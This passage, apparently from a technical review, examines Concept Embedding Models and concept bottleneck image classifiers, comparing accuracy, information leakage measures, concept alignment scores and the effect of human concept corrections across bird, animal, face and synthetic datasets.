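Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, with three training runs per model. Besides the birds and CelebA, they used Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 85 concepts and 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 143 machine-generated concepts. They also trained models on only a quarter of the bird concepts and a tenth of the animal concepts. Their scalar model was jointly trained and used soft scores.

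| Task | Scalar | Hybrid | CEM | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, all concepts | 70.97 | 73.65 | 76.67 | 71.18 |
| Birds, a quarter | 56.46 | 72.13 | 74.42 | 71.42 |
| Animals, all concepts | 87.52 | 88.18 | 91.07 | 89.20 |
| Animals, a tenth | 76.28 | 89.39 | 90.12 | 89.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.97 | 79.12 | 80.05 | 80.79 |
| CelebA | 24.18 | 35.43 | 34.89 | 25.39 |

When most of the concepts were removed, the CEM's lead over the scalar model grew from 6 to 18 points on the birds and from 4 to 14 on the animals, almost entirely because the scalar model got worse.

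Missing concepts do not explain the whole drop. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much the remaining concepts reveal by training a linear classifier on the true values of the same kind of shortened list. On the animals, with 9 concepts, this classifier reached 76.2%, a hard-score bottleneck 68.2% and the CEM 91.9%. The CEM must have been using information that the nine concepts lack.

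On the birds, with 22 concepts, the classifier given the true concept values reached 84.9%, the hard-score bottleneck 47.9% and the CEM 64.8%. Missing concepts can explain only about 15 points of the hard-score bottleneck's errors. Most of the rest must come from mistakes in predicting the 22 concepts, which a CEM can partly make up for by passing on other evidence from the photograph. The 84.9% is a generous standard, though, because the true values describe the species and may include features that a given photograph does not show. Marcou and colleagues also found that, in this setting, the CEM only tied with an ordinary network on the birds and was slightly less accurate on the animals.

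In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on artificial data. They generated pictures of two types of robot, with a known rule linking body parts to type, and trained each model ten times. With all seven relevant concepts annotated, the scalar model classified 84.5% of robots correctly and the CEM 84.2%. They then replaced the concept for foot shape with six concepts for specific kinds of foot, although the test robots had ten kinds. For 40% of the test robots, all six foot concepts were false, so no concept recorded whether the feet were flat or pointed. The scalar model's accuracy fell to 77.6%, while the CEM's rose to 85.8%.

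An ordinary network still did better, at 88%. The CEM's vectors contained the missing foot shape: a separate classifier identified it from them with 99% accuracy when Skirzyński and colleagues trained the classifier on robots with the unfamiliar feet. Its accuracy on those feet ranged from 30% to 90% when they trained it on familiar feet instead. The CEM had also learned only from familiar feet, so it made little use of the information.

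Embeddings did not help on one task in the same benchmark. A model must decide whether a completed sudoku grid is valid, using 27 concepts that record whether each row, column and block is correct. These concepts fully determine the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues measured what share of grids a model could label with 99% accuracy, leaving the rest to a person. With clear images, the scalar model could label 80% and the CEM 73%, a difference within the variation between runs. With blurred images, the scalar model could label 59% and the CEM 36%.

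### Choosing a fair scalar baseline

All the scalar models in the 2022 comparison had linear label predictors with fixed weights, whereas a CEM's weights vary with the input. Any nonlinear predictor might therefore have produced the improvement attributed to the embeddings.

On XOR, that could be the entire 48-point gap, because a small network with one hidden layer can solve the task from accurate scores for the two concepts alone. The 2022 paper presents Dot as a case of incomplete concepts, but the linear predictor also contributes to the gap there. The best guess from the true concepts is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. This is the XOR rule, which a linear predictor cannot follow. A nonlinear predictor could raise accuracy from 48% to about 75%. Only the remaining 22 points, up to the CEM's 97%, need information that the concepts do not contain. On CelebA, no predictor can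 infer the two withheld attributes with certainty from the six supplied ones.

Neither a nonlinear predictor nor a CEM has a fixed weight per concept that a person could list, so lacking one is a poor reason to leave models with nonlinear predictors out of the comparison.

Accuracy also depends on λ, the weight on the concept loss. Parisini and colleagues trained soft-score models on complete and incomplete lists of concepts. At low λ, leakage kept label accuracy about the same for both, but at high λ the models with incomplete lists lost accuracy. Leakage can even let a linear predictor solve XOR. An encoder could score both concepts 0.51 when both are present, and score them 1 and 0.49 when only one is. Every score still rounds to the correct value, but the totals are 1.02 and 1.49, so a linear predictor can tell the two cases apart. The soft-score model in the 2022 comparison, trained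 with λ at 1, did not learn such a solution. A reported gap between a CEM and a scalar model therefore depends partly on how much leakage the scalar model's training allowed.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual 112 attributes of the bird dataset using the original annotations, in which one person recorded the attributes of each photograph. Given these annotated values, the best of several classifiers, some of them nonlinear, named the species correctly only 37.5% of the time. The list of attributes is complete when every photograph carries its species' majority values, but far from complete when the values describe the photograph itself. The 37.5% is not a strict limit, since the annotations contain errors and an image can show degrees of a property that a yes-or-no value omits.

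When Saralajew and colleagues trained on these individual annotations, the scalar model reached 58.2% and the CEM 67.5%. Both were well above the accuracy that the annotated concepts supported, so the CEM gained more from other information than the 9-point gap between the models. With the species-level annotations, the scalar model reached 72.6% and the CEM 76.9%. A linear classifier given only the CEM's concept scores reached 69.7%, about 7 points less than the CEM reached with its vectors.

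## What the concept scores leave out in a Concept Embedding Model

A person inspecting a CEM sees the concept scores, while the label predictor uses the concept vectors. The person is therefore in much the same position as the linear classifier that Saralajew and colleagues gave only the scores. How much information the scores leave out depends on the task and has proved difficult to measure.

### Equal scores, different effects

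Photographs A and B in the worked example had the same concept score, 0.90, and opposite labels. They belong to a larger family. Let the positive vector be (2, t) and keep everything else as before. The scoring function ignores the second entry, so the score is 0.90 for every t. The label's logit is

0.9 × (2 − t) − 0.1 = 1.7 − 0.9t,

and the weight on the concept score is 3 − t.

| t | Concept score | Weight on the score | Label logit | Label |
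|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (photograph A) | 0.90 | 3 | 1.7 | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.1 | no |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | −1.0 | no |
| 4 (photograph B) | 0.90 | −1 | −1.9 | no |

At t = 3, changing the concept's score would not change the label. A person cannot tell from the score of 0.90 how much the concept affects the label in this photograph, or in which direction.

In a scalar bottleneck, two inputs with identical scores always get the same label. Any leaked information is in the scores themselves, though it may be hidden in their later digits, as with the small differences between "fur" and "tail" that separated cats from dogs. In a CEM, the extra information can be entirely in the vectors, so showing more digits of the scores may not reveal it.

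The example proves only that the architecture allows this, but the accuracy figures from 2022 show that trained models do it too. In the XOR task, the linear label predictor adds up one contribution from each concept's vector. If each vector depended only on its own input number, then, as with scalar scores, the predictor would mislabel at least one of the four combinations of low and high values and get at most 75% of labels right. The CEM got 99%, so at least one vector must have carried information about the other concept. Because the two concepts are independent in this task, this is interconcept leakage.

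A person can work out the label from the two concept scores in the XOR task, but not in the Dot task. When both concepts are present in a Dot input, the label is "yes" about a quarter of the time and "no" otherwise. The CEM was right on 97% of all Dot inputs, but a person who reads the scores as "both present" has the same explanation for a "yes" as for a "no".

### Two scores for leakage

Parisini and colleagues set out to measure how much extra information a concept's representation holds, with medical uses in mind. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread. Doctors define and assess grade and stage separately, but the two are correlated, so a model's representation of grade may also contain information about stage.

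They propose a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for task leakage and an interconcept leakage score (ICL) for leakage between concepts. The scores rest on two differences:

CTL, for concept i: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)

ICL, for concepts i and j: I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The second difference compares two learned representations, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga's inequality compares one learned representation with the true value of another concept, so they can give different results. For example, if blurred photographs push the scores for wing colour and beak shape towards 0.5 together, the scores share information about blur, and ICL rises even though neither score reveals the other concept's true value.

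A small example from the paper illustrates what CTL measures. The label is "yes" when at least one of two concepts is present. If the concepts were independent and each present half the time, the true value of one concept would provide 0.31 of the 0.81 bits needed to determine the label. A representation that fully determined the label would provide all 0.81 bits, 0.5 more than the concept itself. Parisini and colleagues plotted the scores that three scalar models gave to the first concept. In the hard-score model, the distribution was close to that of the true concept, apart from a group of uncertain cases near 0.5. In a soft-score model with λ at 1, the scores also depended somewhat on the label and the other concept. With λ at 0.01, the distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's.

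The hard-score model and the soft-score model with λ at 1 had essentially the same concept accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls, not on any structure within each side. The area under the ROC curve differed between the two models, but Parisini and colleagues found it too insensitive in more complex cases.

An earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, trains a small network for every ordered pair of concepts, or 12,432 networks for 112 concepts. Each network predicts the true value of one concept from the learned representation of the other. Parisini and colleagues found that the score was fairly high even for hard-score models, which by their definition cannot leak, and that it changed considerably when they recomputed it for the same model. It also does not measure task leakage, which they found to be the larger effect in scalar models.

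In the paper that introduced them, the CTL and ICL scores predicted well how far a scalar model's accuracy falls short when it is given every true concept value. The shortfall is measured against the accuracy of the same kind of label predictor trained on true values from the start. A shortfall means that the model's label predictor had learned to rely on something other than the true concepts.

### Why vectors need different treatment

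CTL has to include a CEM's blended vectors, because it can miss the leakage entirely when applied only to the displayed scores. Suppose photographs A and B are equally common and the model sees nothing else. The concept score is 0.90 for both, so it provides no information about the predicted label. The blended vector is (1.8, 0.1) for one photograph and (1.8, 3.7) for the other, so it determines the predicted label and provides one bit of information about it.

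Including the embeddings creates a different problem, because a high CTL is then close to guaranteed and mostly confirms what the designers intended. The true value of a yes-or-no concept carries at most one bit of information, while identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A scalar score could in principle encode that much in its digits, but a CEM gives each concept 16 numbers and trains them to help identify the species.

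ICL has a more basic problem: the mutual information in its definition is infinite in principle, even before training, as with the information plane. Each vector in the bird model can hold the whole latent code, so one can usually reconstruct the code from the positive vector for black wings and then compute the positive vector for a hooked beak. A finite estimate can only reflect how easily a particular method can extract the shared information from a limited number of examples. That is still useful, since a linear label predictor also needs information in a usable form, but it is not the quantity ICL is defined to measure.

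### Leakage in trained embeddings

Parisini and colleagues trained CEMs on three synthetic datasets, and a later version of their paper added the birds and HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images. The embeddings clustered by label at every setting they tried. The vectors for a single concept split into "present" and "absent", and they also grouped by the answer the model was supposed to work out from the concepts.

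Increasing λ, the weight on the concept annotations, is the standard way to reduce leakage in a scalar bottleneck. In the CEMs, a larger λ did reduce leakage in the concept scores, but the embeddings shared more information with one another, which a check of the scores alone would miss. The embeddings probably shared more because stronger supervision forces the latent code to represent every concept clearly, and each concept's vector is large enough to hold everything in the code.

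How much this matters depends partly on one's view of leakage between concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when the concepts are incomplete, but argues that interconcept leakage is always undesirable. By that standard, the rise in interconcept leakage with λ is a worse result for CEMs than their high task leakage. Parisini and colleagues are a little more lenient about interconcept leakage in scalar models. They regard it as a secondary problem and note that it can help to correct errors, because a model that misjudges one concept can recover the information from another. Interconcept leakage is also useful in XOR, where the linear predictor would fail without it. But the concept scores don't show the leakage even when it is useful. The first XOR vector may represent "the first concept is present and the second is absent",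 while its displayed score refers only to the first.

Parisini and colleagues softened their verdict on CEMs between the preprint and the journal version. In the May 2025 preprint, they wrote that CEMs "generally fail to be interpretable for any choice of their hyperparameters", meaning settings such as λ and the length of the vectors. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, they drop this general claim and present CEMs as a case study. They describe the models' task leakage as "present by design" and report interconcept leakage and alignment leakage (the advantage that RandInt gives the matching vector) as additional findings. The milder wording fits the evidence better. The measurements show that the vectors hold a lot of information that the scores don't display, but whether that makes a model uninterpretable depends on what a person wants to do with it.

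### How far to trust the estimates

Parisini and colleagues use the KSG estimator for the mutual information between vectors and labels, because it can't be computed directly from a few thousand examples. Roughly, the estimator finds the distance from each example to its nearest neighbours using both quantities together, then counts how many other examples lie within that distance using each quantity alone. If knowing one quantity narrows down the other, these counts are small and the estimate is high.

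A nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information can be far too low for 16-dimensional vectors. If one entry of a vector is 0 or 1 according to the label, and the other fifteen vary widely for unrelated reasons, the vector determines the label completely. But its nearest neighbours depend almost entirely on the fifteen irrelevant entries, so the estimate may be close to zero. Multiplying the informative entry by 1,000 would raise the estimate sharply without changing the true mutual information.

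The error in this example makes leakage look smaller than it is, so the main finding, that embeddings contain a lot of information about the label, is fairly safe. The label clusters also support this finding, and they are visible without estimating the amount of information. The trend with λ is less certain, because training with a larger λ may change the relative sizes of a vector's entries, and that alone could change the estimate.

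With synthetic data, the researcher knows the rule that generates the labels and can control how the concepts are correlated, so there is little doubt about the terms that CTL and ICL subtract. On the bird dataset, those terms depend on the majority vote, which makes every attribute look more closely tied to species than it is in individual photographs. But simple synthetic tasks may produce stronger label clusters than a task with many labels and noisy annotations would, and results on the two real datasets only partly resolve this concern.

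The evidence for CTL and ICL is that they predict how scalar models respond when given true concept values. Parisini and colleagues say that this test does not measure interpretability in a CEM, where a correction selects a whole vector. The scores therefore have no comparable external check for embeddings.

### A measure that conditions on the true concepts

Makonnen and colleagues estimate their measure, I(Y; Ĉ | C), without estimating distances between vectors. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the learned representations. The estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average losses on test data. If the representations lower the loss, they must contain information about the label that the concepts do not.

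They tested the estimate on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 random features. Some features determined the concepts, and others affected both the label and the simulated concept scores without affecting the true concepts. They tried 30 splits between the two groups and checked whether the estimate fell as the second group shrank. It generally did, but the result depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, showed the decrease most reliably. Random forests often gave negative estimates, even though an amount of information can't be negative. This happens when the classifier with more inputs makes worse predictions.

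In a preliminary experiment, Makonnen and colleagues also trained soft-score bottlenecks on this data and found that leakage fell as λ rose, which agrees with Parisini and colleagues' finding for concept scores. They did not test a CEM, although they name it as a kind of model more prone to leakage. A CEM trained on the birds would be a hard case for their method, because the second classifier would receive 1,792 extra numbers per photograph, with only a few thousand photographs to learn from. If the classifier fails to extract information that is in the vectors, the method will underestimate the leakage.

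The measure also has an upper limit. The model computes its representations from the input, so they cannot add more information about the label than the input itself does:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) ≤ I(Y; X | C).

When the concepts are complete, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the measure must be too. In the XOR task it is exactly zero for every model, including the CEM whose vectors must share information about each other's concepts. On the birds with species-level annotations, it would be near zero even if the vector for black wings identified the species, while CTL would be high. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing their measure by I(Y; X | C) to put it on a fixed scale, but with complete concepts this divides one near-zero number by another. The measure would be most informative for a CEM with incomplete concepts.

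### What the concept alignment score tests

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced CEMs to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and they offered evidence on both. Their main evidence for interpretability was the concept alignment score (CAS), which they designed because ordinary concept accuracy does not apply to a vector.

To compute it, one takes a concept's representations for all the test inputs and groups them into ρ clusters of nearby points. The homogeneity of the clusters is

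h = 1 − H(C | Π) / H(C),

where C is the true value of the concept and Π is the cluster an input belongs to. It equals 1 when every cluster contains only inputs with the concept or only inputs without it, and 0 when the clusters provide no information about the concept. The CAS averages h over all the concepts and over many values of ρ, from two clusters up to the number of test inputs. The table gives the average results of five runs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

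| Task | Hard scores | Soft scores | Hybrid | CEM | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.86 | 99.92 | 98.53 | 98.79 | 79.65 |
| Trigonometric | 85.80 | 97.84 | 73.75 | 97.55 | 63.02 |
| Dot | 93.40 | 87.86 | 72.66 | 95.98 | 57.31 |
| Birds | 81.18 | 80.79 | 83.19 | 86.14 | 82.12 |
| CelebA | 74.48 | 75.56 | 77.48 | 79.47 | 71.66 |

The CEM's concept alignment score (CAS) matched or beat those of the scalar models in nearly every comparison, which is good evidence that its vectors represent their own concepts well. But the CAS does not measure leakage. If the "present" cluster for a concept splits into one part for "yes" labels and another for "no" labels, both parts are still perfectly homogeneous with respect to the concept. The vectors in the XOR task must contain information about a concept other than their own, yet their CAS was almost 99.

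Extra information can lower the CAS if differences unrelated to the concept dominate the distances between vectors, because the clusters then mix inputs with and without the concept. This probably explains the hybrid model's low CAS on Dot, where it represented each concept by that concept's own score and all 254 unlabelled neurons, which both concepts shared. Extra information does not lower the CAS if it only splits inputs with the same concept label into smaller clusters.

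On the birds, leakage can even raise the score. All photographs of a species have the same annotations, so clusters that each contain a single species are perfectly homogeneous for every concept, and a representation that encoded only the species would score very well. The network trained without concept annotations supports this, as it scored 82, slightly above both scalar bottlenecks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues noticed this result and gave a similar explanation, that some bird concepts occur only in particular species. On CelebA, where they chose balanced attributes, the network without concepts scored lowest.

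In practice, the score is also well above zero even for an uninformative representation. When every test input has its own cluster, h is 1 whatever the representation contains. If the clusters were equal in size, a representation unrelated to a balanced concept would average about 49 over all values of ρ. The network without concepts scores 57 on Dot, so it is close to what noise would score, and the CEM's 4-point lead over that network on the birds is hard to interpret.

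*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) defines alignment more strictly, so that an aligned representation cannot leak. It treats leakage as a failure to separate content, which is what a concept is supposed to represent, from style, which is everything else that varies in the input. For example, suppose a label depends only on an object's position. If someone can predict the label from concepts unrelated to position, those concepts are not aligned. A CEM could have a CAS of 100 and still not be aligned by this definition.

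### One set of clusters, two readings

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also plotted the embeddings for "has white wings" using t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. The points formed two clear groups, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. The hybrid model's unlabelled neurons showed no such clear separation.

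Each of the CEM's groups contained smaller clusters, and the nearest neighbours of a test photograph tended to show the same kind of bird. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that the model had learned a hierarchy in which the vectors divide first by concept and then, within each half, by label. They saw this as a strength because it suggested that the embeddings capture more meaning than a yes-or-no annotation.

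Parisini and colleagues observe the same phenomenon, vectors that cluster by label, and count it as leakage. The clusters are largely undisputed, but they have two possible explanations. A richer representation of white wings might distinguish a gull's wing from a magpie's, which would also group the vectors by species. But the model could produce identical clusters by recognising the beak and storing the result under "white wings". A plot of the vectors can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing them would require changing the beak in the photograph while leaving the wings alone, then checking whether the wing vector moved.

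### Predicting concepts the model never saw

The last piece of evidence from 2022 is a test in which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM and a hybrid model on the birds with only 28 randomly chosen concepts. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each of the 84 withheld concepts from the model's whole bottleneck. Averaged over five runs, the classifiers' accuracy was 94.33% for the CEM and 91.83% for the hybrid. The researchers took this as support for the view that the CEM's bottleneck is "considerably more interpretable".

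The figure needs a baseline because most of the attributes are absent from most birds, but the paper gives none. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues sort the 112 concepts into 28 groups, each made up of mutually exclusive concepts such as the possible wing colours. If the groups are exclusive, a bird can have at most 28 of the 112 concepts, so a classifier that always answered "absent" would be right at least 75% of the time. Choosing the more common answer for each concept would do at least as well. The classifiers clearly beat 75%, but the relevant range starts at 75% or higher rather than at 0.

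Knowledge of the species could account for most of the remainder. The CEM in this test named the species correctly for 76.8% of photographs, and the species determines all 84 withheld annotations. A classifier that got every withheld concept right for those photographs and three quarters of them right for the others would average 94.2%, almost exactly the CEM's result. Three quarters is plausible because models tend to confuse species that look alike. The CEM's accuracy on the 28 concepts it had trained on was 95.5%, only about a point higher than on the withheld ones. Such a small gap is easier to explain if the information about attributes comes mostly from the species than if the model recognises each attribute separately.

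The same calculation gives 94.3% for the hybrid model, which classified species slightly more accurately than the CEM but scored 91.8% on the withheld concepts. So species accuracy does not explain the gap between the two models on those concepts. The CEM's bottleneck probably holds the information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

The test doesn't establish that the vectors hold more than the concepts they are named after, so it doesn't establish either rich semantics or leakage. The true values of the 28 training concepts may reveal most of the other 84. Marcou and colleagues' linear classifier identified 84.9% of species from the true values of just 22 concepts, and a correct species determines every other annotation. A bottleneck with accurate scores and no leakage might therefore match the CEM. Training the same 84 classifiers on the 28 true values, and again on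 the CEM's 28 scores without its vectors, would check this. The test also uses the whole bottleneck at once, so it doesn't show which vectors hold the information. Predicting beak shape from only the vector for "has white wings" would test more directly what that vector contains.

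## What happens when a person corrects a concept

Correcting a concept score in a CEM only selects one of two vectors that the network has already computed from the photograph, so any extra information in the selected vector remains after the correction.

### What a correction leaves in place

Suppose a birder sees that the concept is present in photographs A and B of the worked example and sets both scores to 1. The label predictor receives (2, 0) for photograph A and (2, 4) for photograph B, which gives logits of 2 and −2. The label's probability is therefore 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B, although the birder gave the same information about both.

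A scalar bottleneck cannot behave this way once a person has corrected every concept, because it then contains only the corrected values. Until then, the uncorrected soft scores keep any leaked information, which may include information about concepts the person has already corrected.

Removing the extra information can also make predictions worse. In the Trigonometric task, an input with h₁ = 3 and h₂ = −1 had scores of 0.95 and 0.27, and their sum of more than 1 correctly indicated "yes". Both scores already round to the true values, but if a person confirms them, they become 1 and 0. The sum is then exactly 1, and the predictor no longer has the information about which number is further from zero. A CEM's vectors can preserve that information through the same correction.

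### Correct and incorrect interventions on birds and faces

In their 2022 tests, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing randomly chosen concept scores with the annotated values. They trained five models of each kind and corrected the same sets of concepts in each. In the bird dataset, they corrected one of the 28 attribute groups at a time.

Correcting concepts made the CEM much more accurate on both the birds and CelebA. The hybrid model started out accurate but hardly improved, and after several corrections even the scalar models overtook it. On the birds, where the list of concepts is complete, independently trained scalar models with soft scores tended to gain more from correct interventions than the CEM did. On CelebA, where the list is incomplete, they gained only a little and the CEM stayed far ahead.

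CEMs trained without RandInt benefited much less from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga later found that correcting such a CEM on the bird dataset with only 22 concepts did not raise its accuracy at all.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then deliberately set concepts to the opposite of their annotated values. The scalar models lost accuracy quickly. The hybrid's accuracy barely changed, as with correct values. The CEM lost little accuracy from a few wrong values but declined as the errors accumulated. The researchers suggest that the vectors for the wrong state still carry information about the task that the label predictor can use, but they leave testing this explanation to future work.

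### Tolerance of mistakes and control over the label

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present this tolerance as a reason to trust CEMs, since experts also make mistakes. The drawback is that the model cannot distinguish a person's correct values from wrong ones, because setting "black wings" to 1 is the same operation in either case.

A model can tolerate errors by giving every correction little effect, as the hybrid does, but then correct values help little too. The CEM gained a lot from correct values and lost little from a few wrong ones, so the effect of a correction must depend on the photograph. If the vector for "black wings, absent" still identifies a crow, then wrongly setting the concept to absent need not change the label, because evidence from the photograph outweighs the person's entry.

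That helps when the person makes a mistake and the network has read the photograph correctly, but it can also preserve a wrong label when the person is right and the network is wrong. A person has less control over how the concepts determine the label in a CEM than in a scalar bottleneck.

Hypothetical questions have the same problem. The 2022 paper describes interventions as a way to ask what the model would predict if, say, a medium-sized black bird were large, which might change the prediction from crow to raven. Such a question deliberately sets a concept to a value that is false for the photograph, but the CEM still uses a vector computed from that photograph. If the vector contains information that the bird is a crow, the label may stay the same for reasons unrelated to size. The tolerance that protects against accidental errors therefore makes these answers harder to interpret.

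### Training a CEM to use help

The intervention-aware CEM (IntCEM) of 2023 replaces RandInt's random corrections with a sequence that the model learns to choose. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues begin each training step by correcting a random set of concepts and drawing T, the number of further corrections to make. A small network, the intervention policy, takes the current bottleneck and a list of the concepts already corrected, and assigns a probability to each possible next concept. The training procedure samples one and corrects it, and the process repeats T times.

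The policy learns by imitation. During training, the true concepts and label are available, so one can calculate which single correction would most increase the probability of the true label. The loss penalizes the policy for choosing differently. The part of the loss that concerns the label is

(L₀ + γᵀ × L_T) / (1 + γᵀ),

where L₀ is the label loss before the sampled sequence, L_T is the label loss after it, and γ is at least 1. If γ were 1.1 and T were 10, the loss after the corrections would receive 72% of the weight. At test time, the policy can also suggest which concept a person should check next.

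IntCEMs gained more from correct interventions than earlier models, but their predictions without corrections were often worse. In the 2025 comparison of models with complete and incomplete concept lists, the uncorrected IntCEM named 73.3% of bird species correctly, against 76.7% for the CEM, although it was 2 points better on CelebA. Its concept scores were also less accurate than the CEM's on the bird and animal tasks, which makes them less reliable for someone who reads them without correcting them. Their average area under the ROC curve was 84.3% on the birds, against 89.6% for the CEM, and 84.3% on the animals, against 94.8%.

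The policy's training target also does not depend on why a correction helps. Selecting the "black wings" vector may raise the probability of "crow" because crows have black wings, or because that vector contains leaked information about crows. Parisini and colleagues list the IntCEM among the designs likely to share the CEM's interpretability problems, but note that each design needs its own evaluation.

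### Whether interventions test interpretability

Correcting every concept in a scalar bottleneck can expose a fault that doesn't show up in its accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft-score models on artificial images of simple objects, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both had essentially perfect concept and label accuracy. When they replaced all the scores with the true values, the model with λ at 0.1 still classified every image correctly, but the other got only about a third right.

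Parisini and colleagues conclude that a poor response to interventions always indicates leakage, but a good response does not rule it out. They argue that this test is even weaker for CEMs. In a scalar model, correcting every concept removes the leaked information, so accuracy falls if the label predictor relied on it. In a CEM, both the positive and the negative vector can contain information about the label, so the label predictor still receives that information whichever vector a correction selects, and accuracy stays high. In their experiments, CEMs with severe leakage could show no shortfall in accuracy after every concept had been corrected.

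Espinosa Zarlenga takes the opposite view, calling the response to interventions an "operational test" of whether a model uses concepts correctly. If a model merely displays concept scores beside an unrelated prediction, correcting them will not improve the label. If accuracy rises as a person supplies more true concepts, the model must be using them in roughly the way the annotators would expect. The test does separate leaky models from one another. On the birds with 22 concepts, CEMs trained with RandInt responded about as well as or better than independently trained scalar models, while large hybrids and jointly trained models that passed logits did not improve.

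The two sides measure partly different things. Parisini and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls short after all the corrections, a test that a model could pass while ignoring its concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga checks whether accuracy rises, and such a model would fail that test. A rising curve is good evidence that the scores influence the label, usually in the right direction. But the curve averages over many photographs, so it does not show how much a concept affected the label for any one of them, or what else the selected vector contributed.

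A network can respond well to corrections without predicting the concepts accurately. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network to predict species well when 22 of its neurons were overwritten with true concept values, but did not train those neurons to predict the concepts. The network became responsive to corrections, yet its neurons predicted their concepts with an average area under the ROC curve of 81%, against 94% for an independently trained scalar model. He presents this as evidence that the right training can tie concepts to particular neurons. But a person could correct this network successfully and still get a less reliable explanation from reading it. Parisini and colleagues are therefore right that intervention curves cannot show that a CEM's explanations are reliable, though the curves are still a fair test of whether correcting it is worthwhile.

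### Photographs unlike the training data

A correction may matter most when the input is damaged but a person can still interpret it, as a radiologist might with a noisy x-ray. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this case and proposed a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a person supplies some concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that uses only those values and ignores the input.

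The researchers added salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces scattered pixel values with extreme ones, to the test images. With 5% noise and 22 bird concepts, the CEM's accuracy without corrections was 24.1%, compared with 74.4% on clean photographs. Even after every concept was corrected, the CEM was less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. The scalar model was equally accurate on both after full correction, because its label predictor then receives the same numbers for a noisy photograph as for a clean one.

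Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the CEM's failure "leakage poisoning". The vectors come from the damaged image, so the extra information in them is damaged too, and correcting the scores does not repair it. When they plotted the CEM's bottlenecks, the noisy and clean photographs formed separate groups and stayed separate after every concept had been corrected. Models that had responded well to interventions on familiar data failed here, which supports Parisini and colleagues' warning that a good intervention curve guarantees little.

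Their remedy, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), divides each vector into a constant part and a part that depends on the photograph. For the positive vector,

cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) × rᵢ⁺(x),

and the negative vector has the same form. The constant c̄ᵢ⁺ is the same for every input, while the residual rᵢ⁺(x) comes from the photograph. H(pᵢ) is the entropy of the concept score in bits, which is 1 at a score of 0.5 and approaches 0 as the score nears 0 or 1. The model keeps 92% of the residual at a score of 0.99, 53% at 0.9 and only 3% at 0.6. The idea is that unfamiliar images tend to produce uncertain scores, which the researchers observed on the noisy birds, so the model reduces the residual when it is least trustworthy.

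A correction selects one of the two vectors but doesn't restore the residual, so for an uncertain concept the label predictor receives little more than a constant, much as it would in a scalar model. Training adds a loss for predicting the label from the constants and true concepts alone, so that the constants are useful without the residuals. It also drops residuals at random. A separate step adjusts the scores to reflect their actual error rates, and at test time the model then averages its predictions over 50 random choices of which residuals to drop.

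On noisy images, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48 points higher than the CEM's and 41 points higher than the IntCEM's. Both maximums came from the animal task with only nine concepts. MixCEM met or nearly met the minimum standard on most tasks, but fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where the researchers attribute the shortfall to noisy concept labels. On clean images without corrections, it stayed within 1.5 points of the CEM on all six tasks. On the 22-concept bird task with 5% noise, it was only slightly more robust than the CEM until a person made corrections, and its accuracy before then was 29.7%.

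The gate works only if the model is uncertain when it should be. A network can wrongly give a concept in an unfamiliar image a score of 0.99, and MixCEM then keeps nearly the whole residual. TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset whose backgrounds predict the species during training but not in the test, is a useful check because its images are clear but misleading. MixCEM beat the IntCEM by more than 10 points there when the concept list was incomplete and every concept was corrected. With the full list and no corrections, the probabilistic concept bottleneck model, which also uses constant concept vectors, did better than MixCEM.

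Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also acknowledge that a person cannot correct a concept that the damage has made unrecognisable, and that corrections do not always restore the accuracy MixCEM has on clean images when the concept list is incomplete. On ordinary photographs with confident scores, MixCEM passes on most of the residual, so two birds with identical corrected concepts can still get different labels.

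### Correcting only some of the concepts

Most intervention curves end with every concept corrected, but a person facing 112 attributes will probably check only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied what happens along the way. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

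where R(S) is the average label loss after those corrections and R(∅) is the loss before any. A positive value means that true information has made the predictions worse on average.

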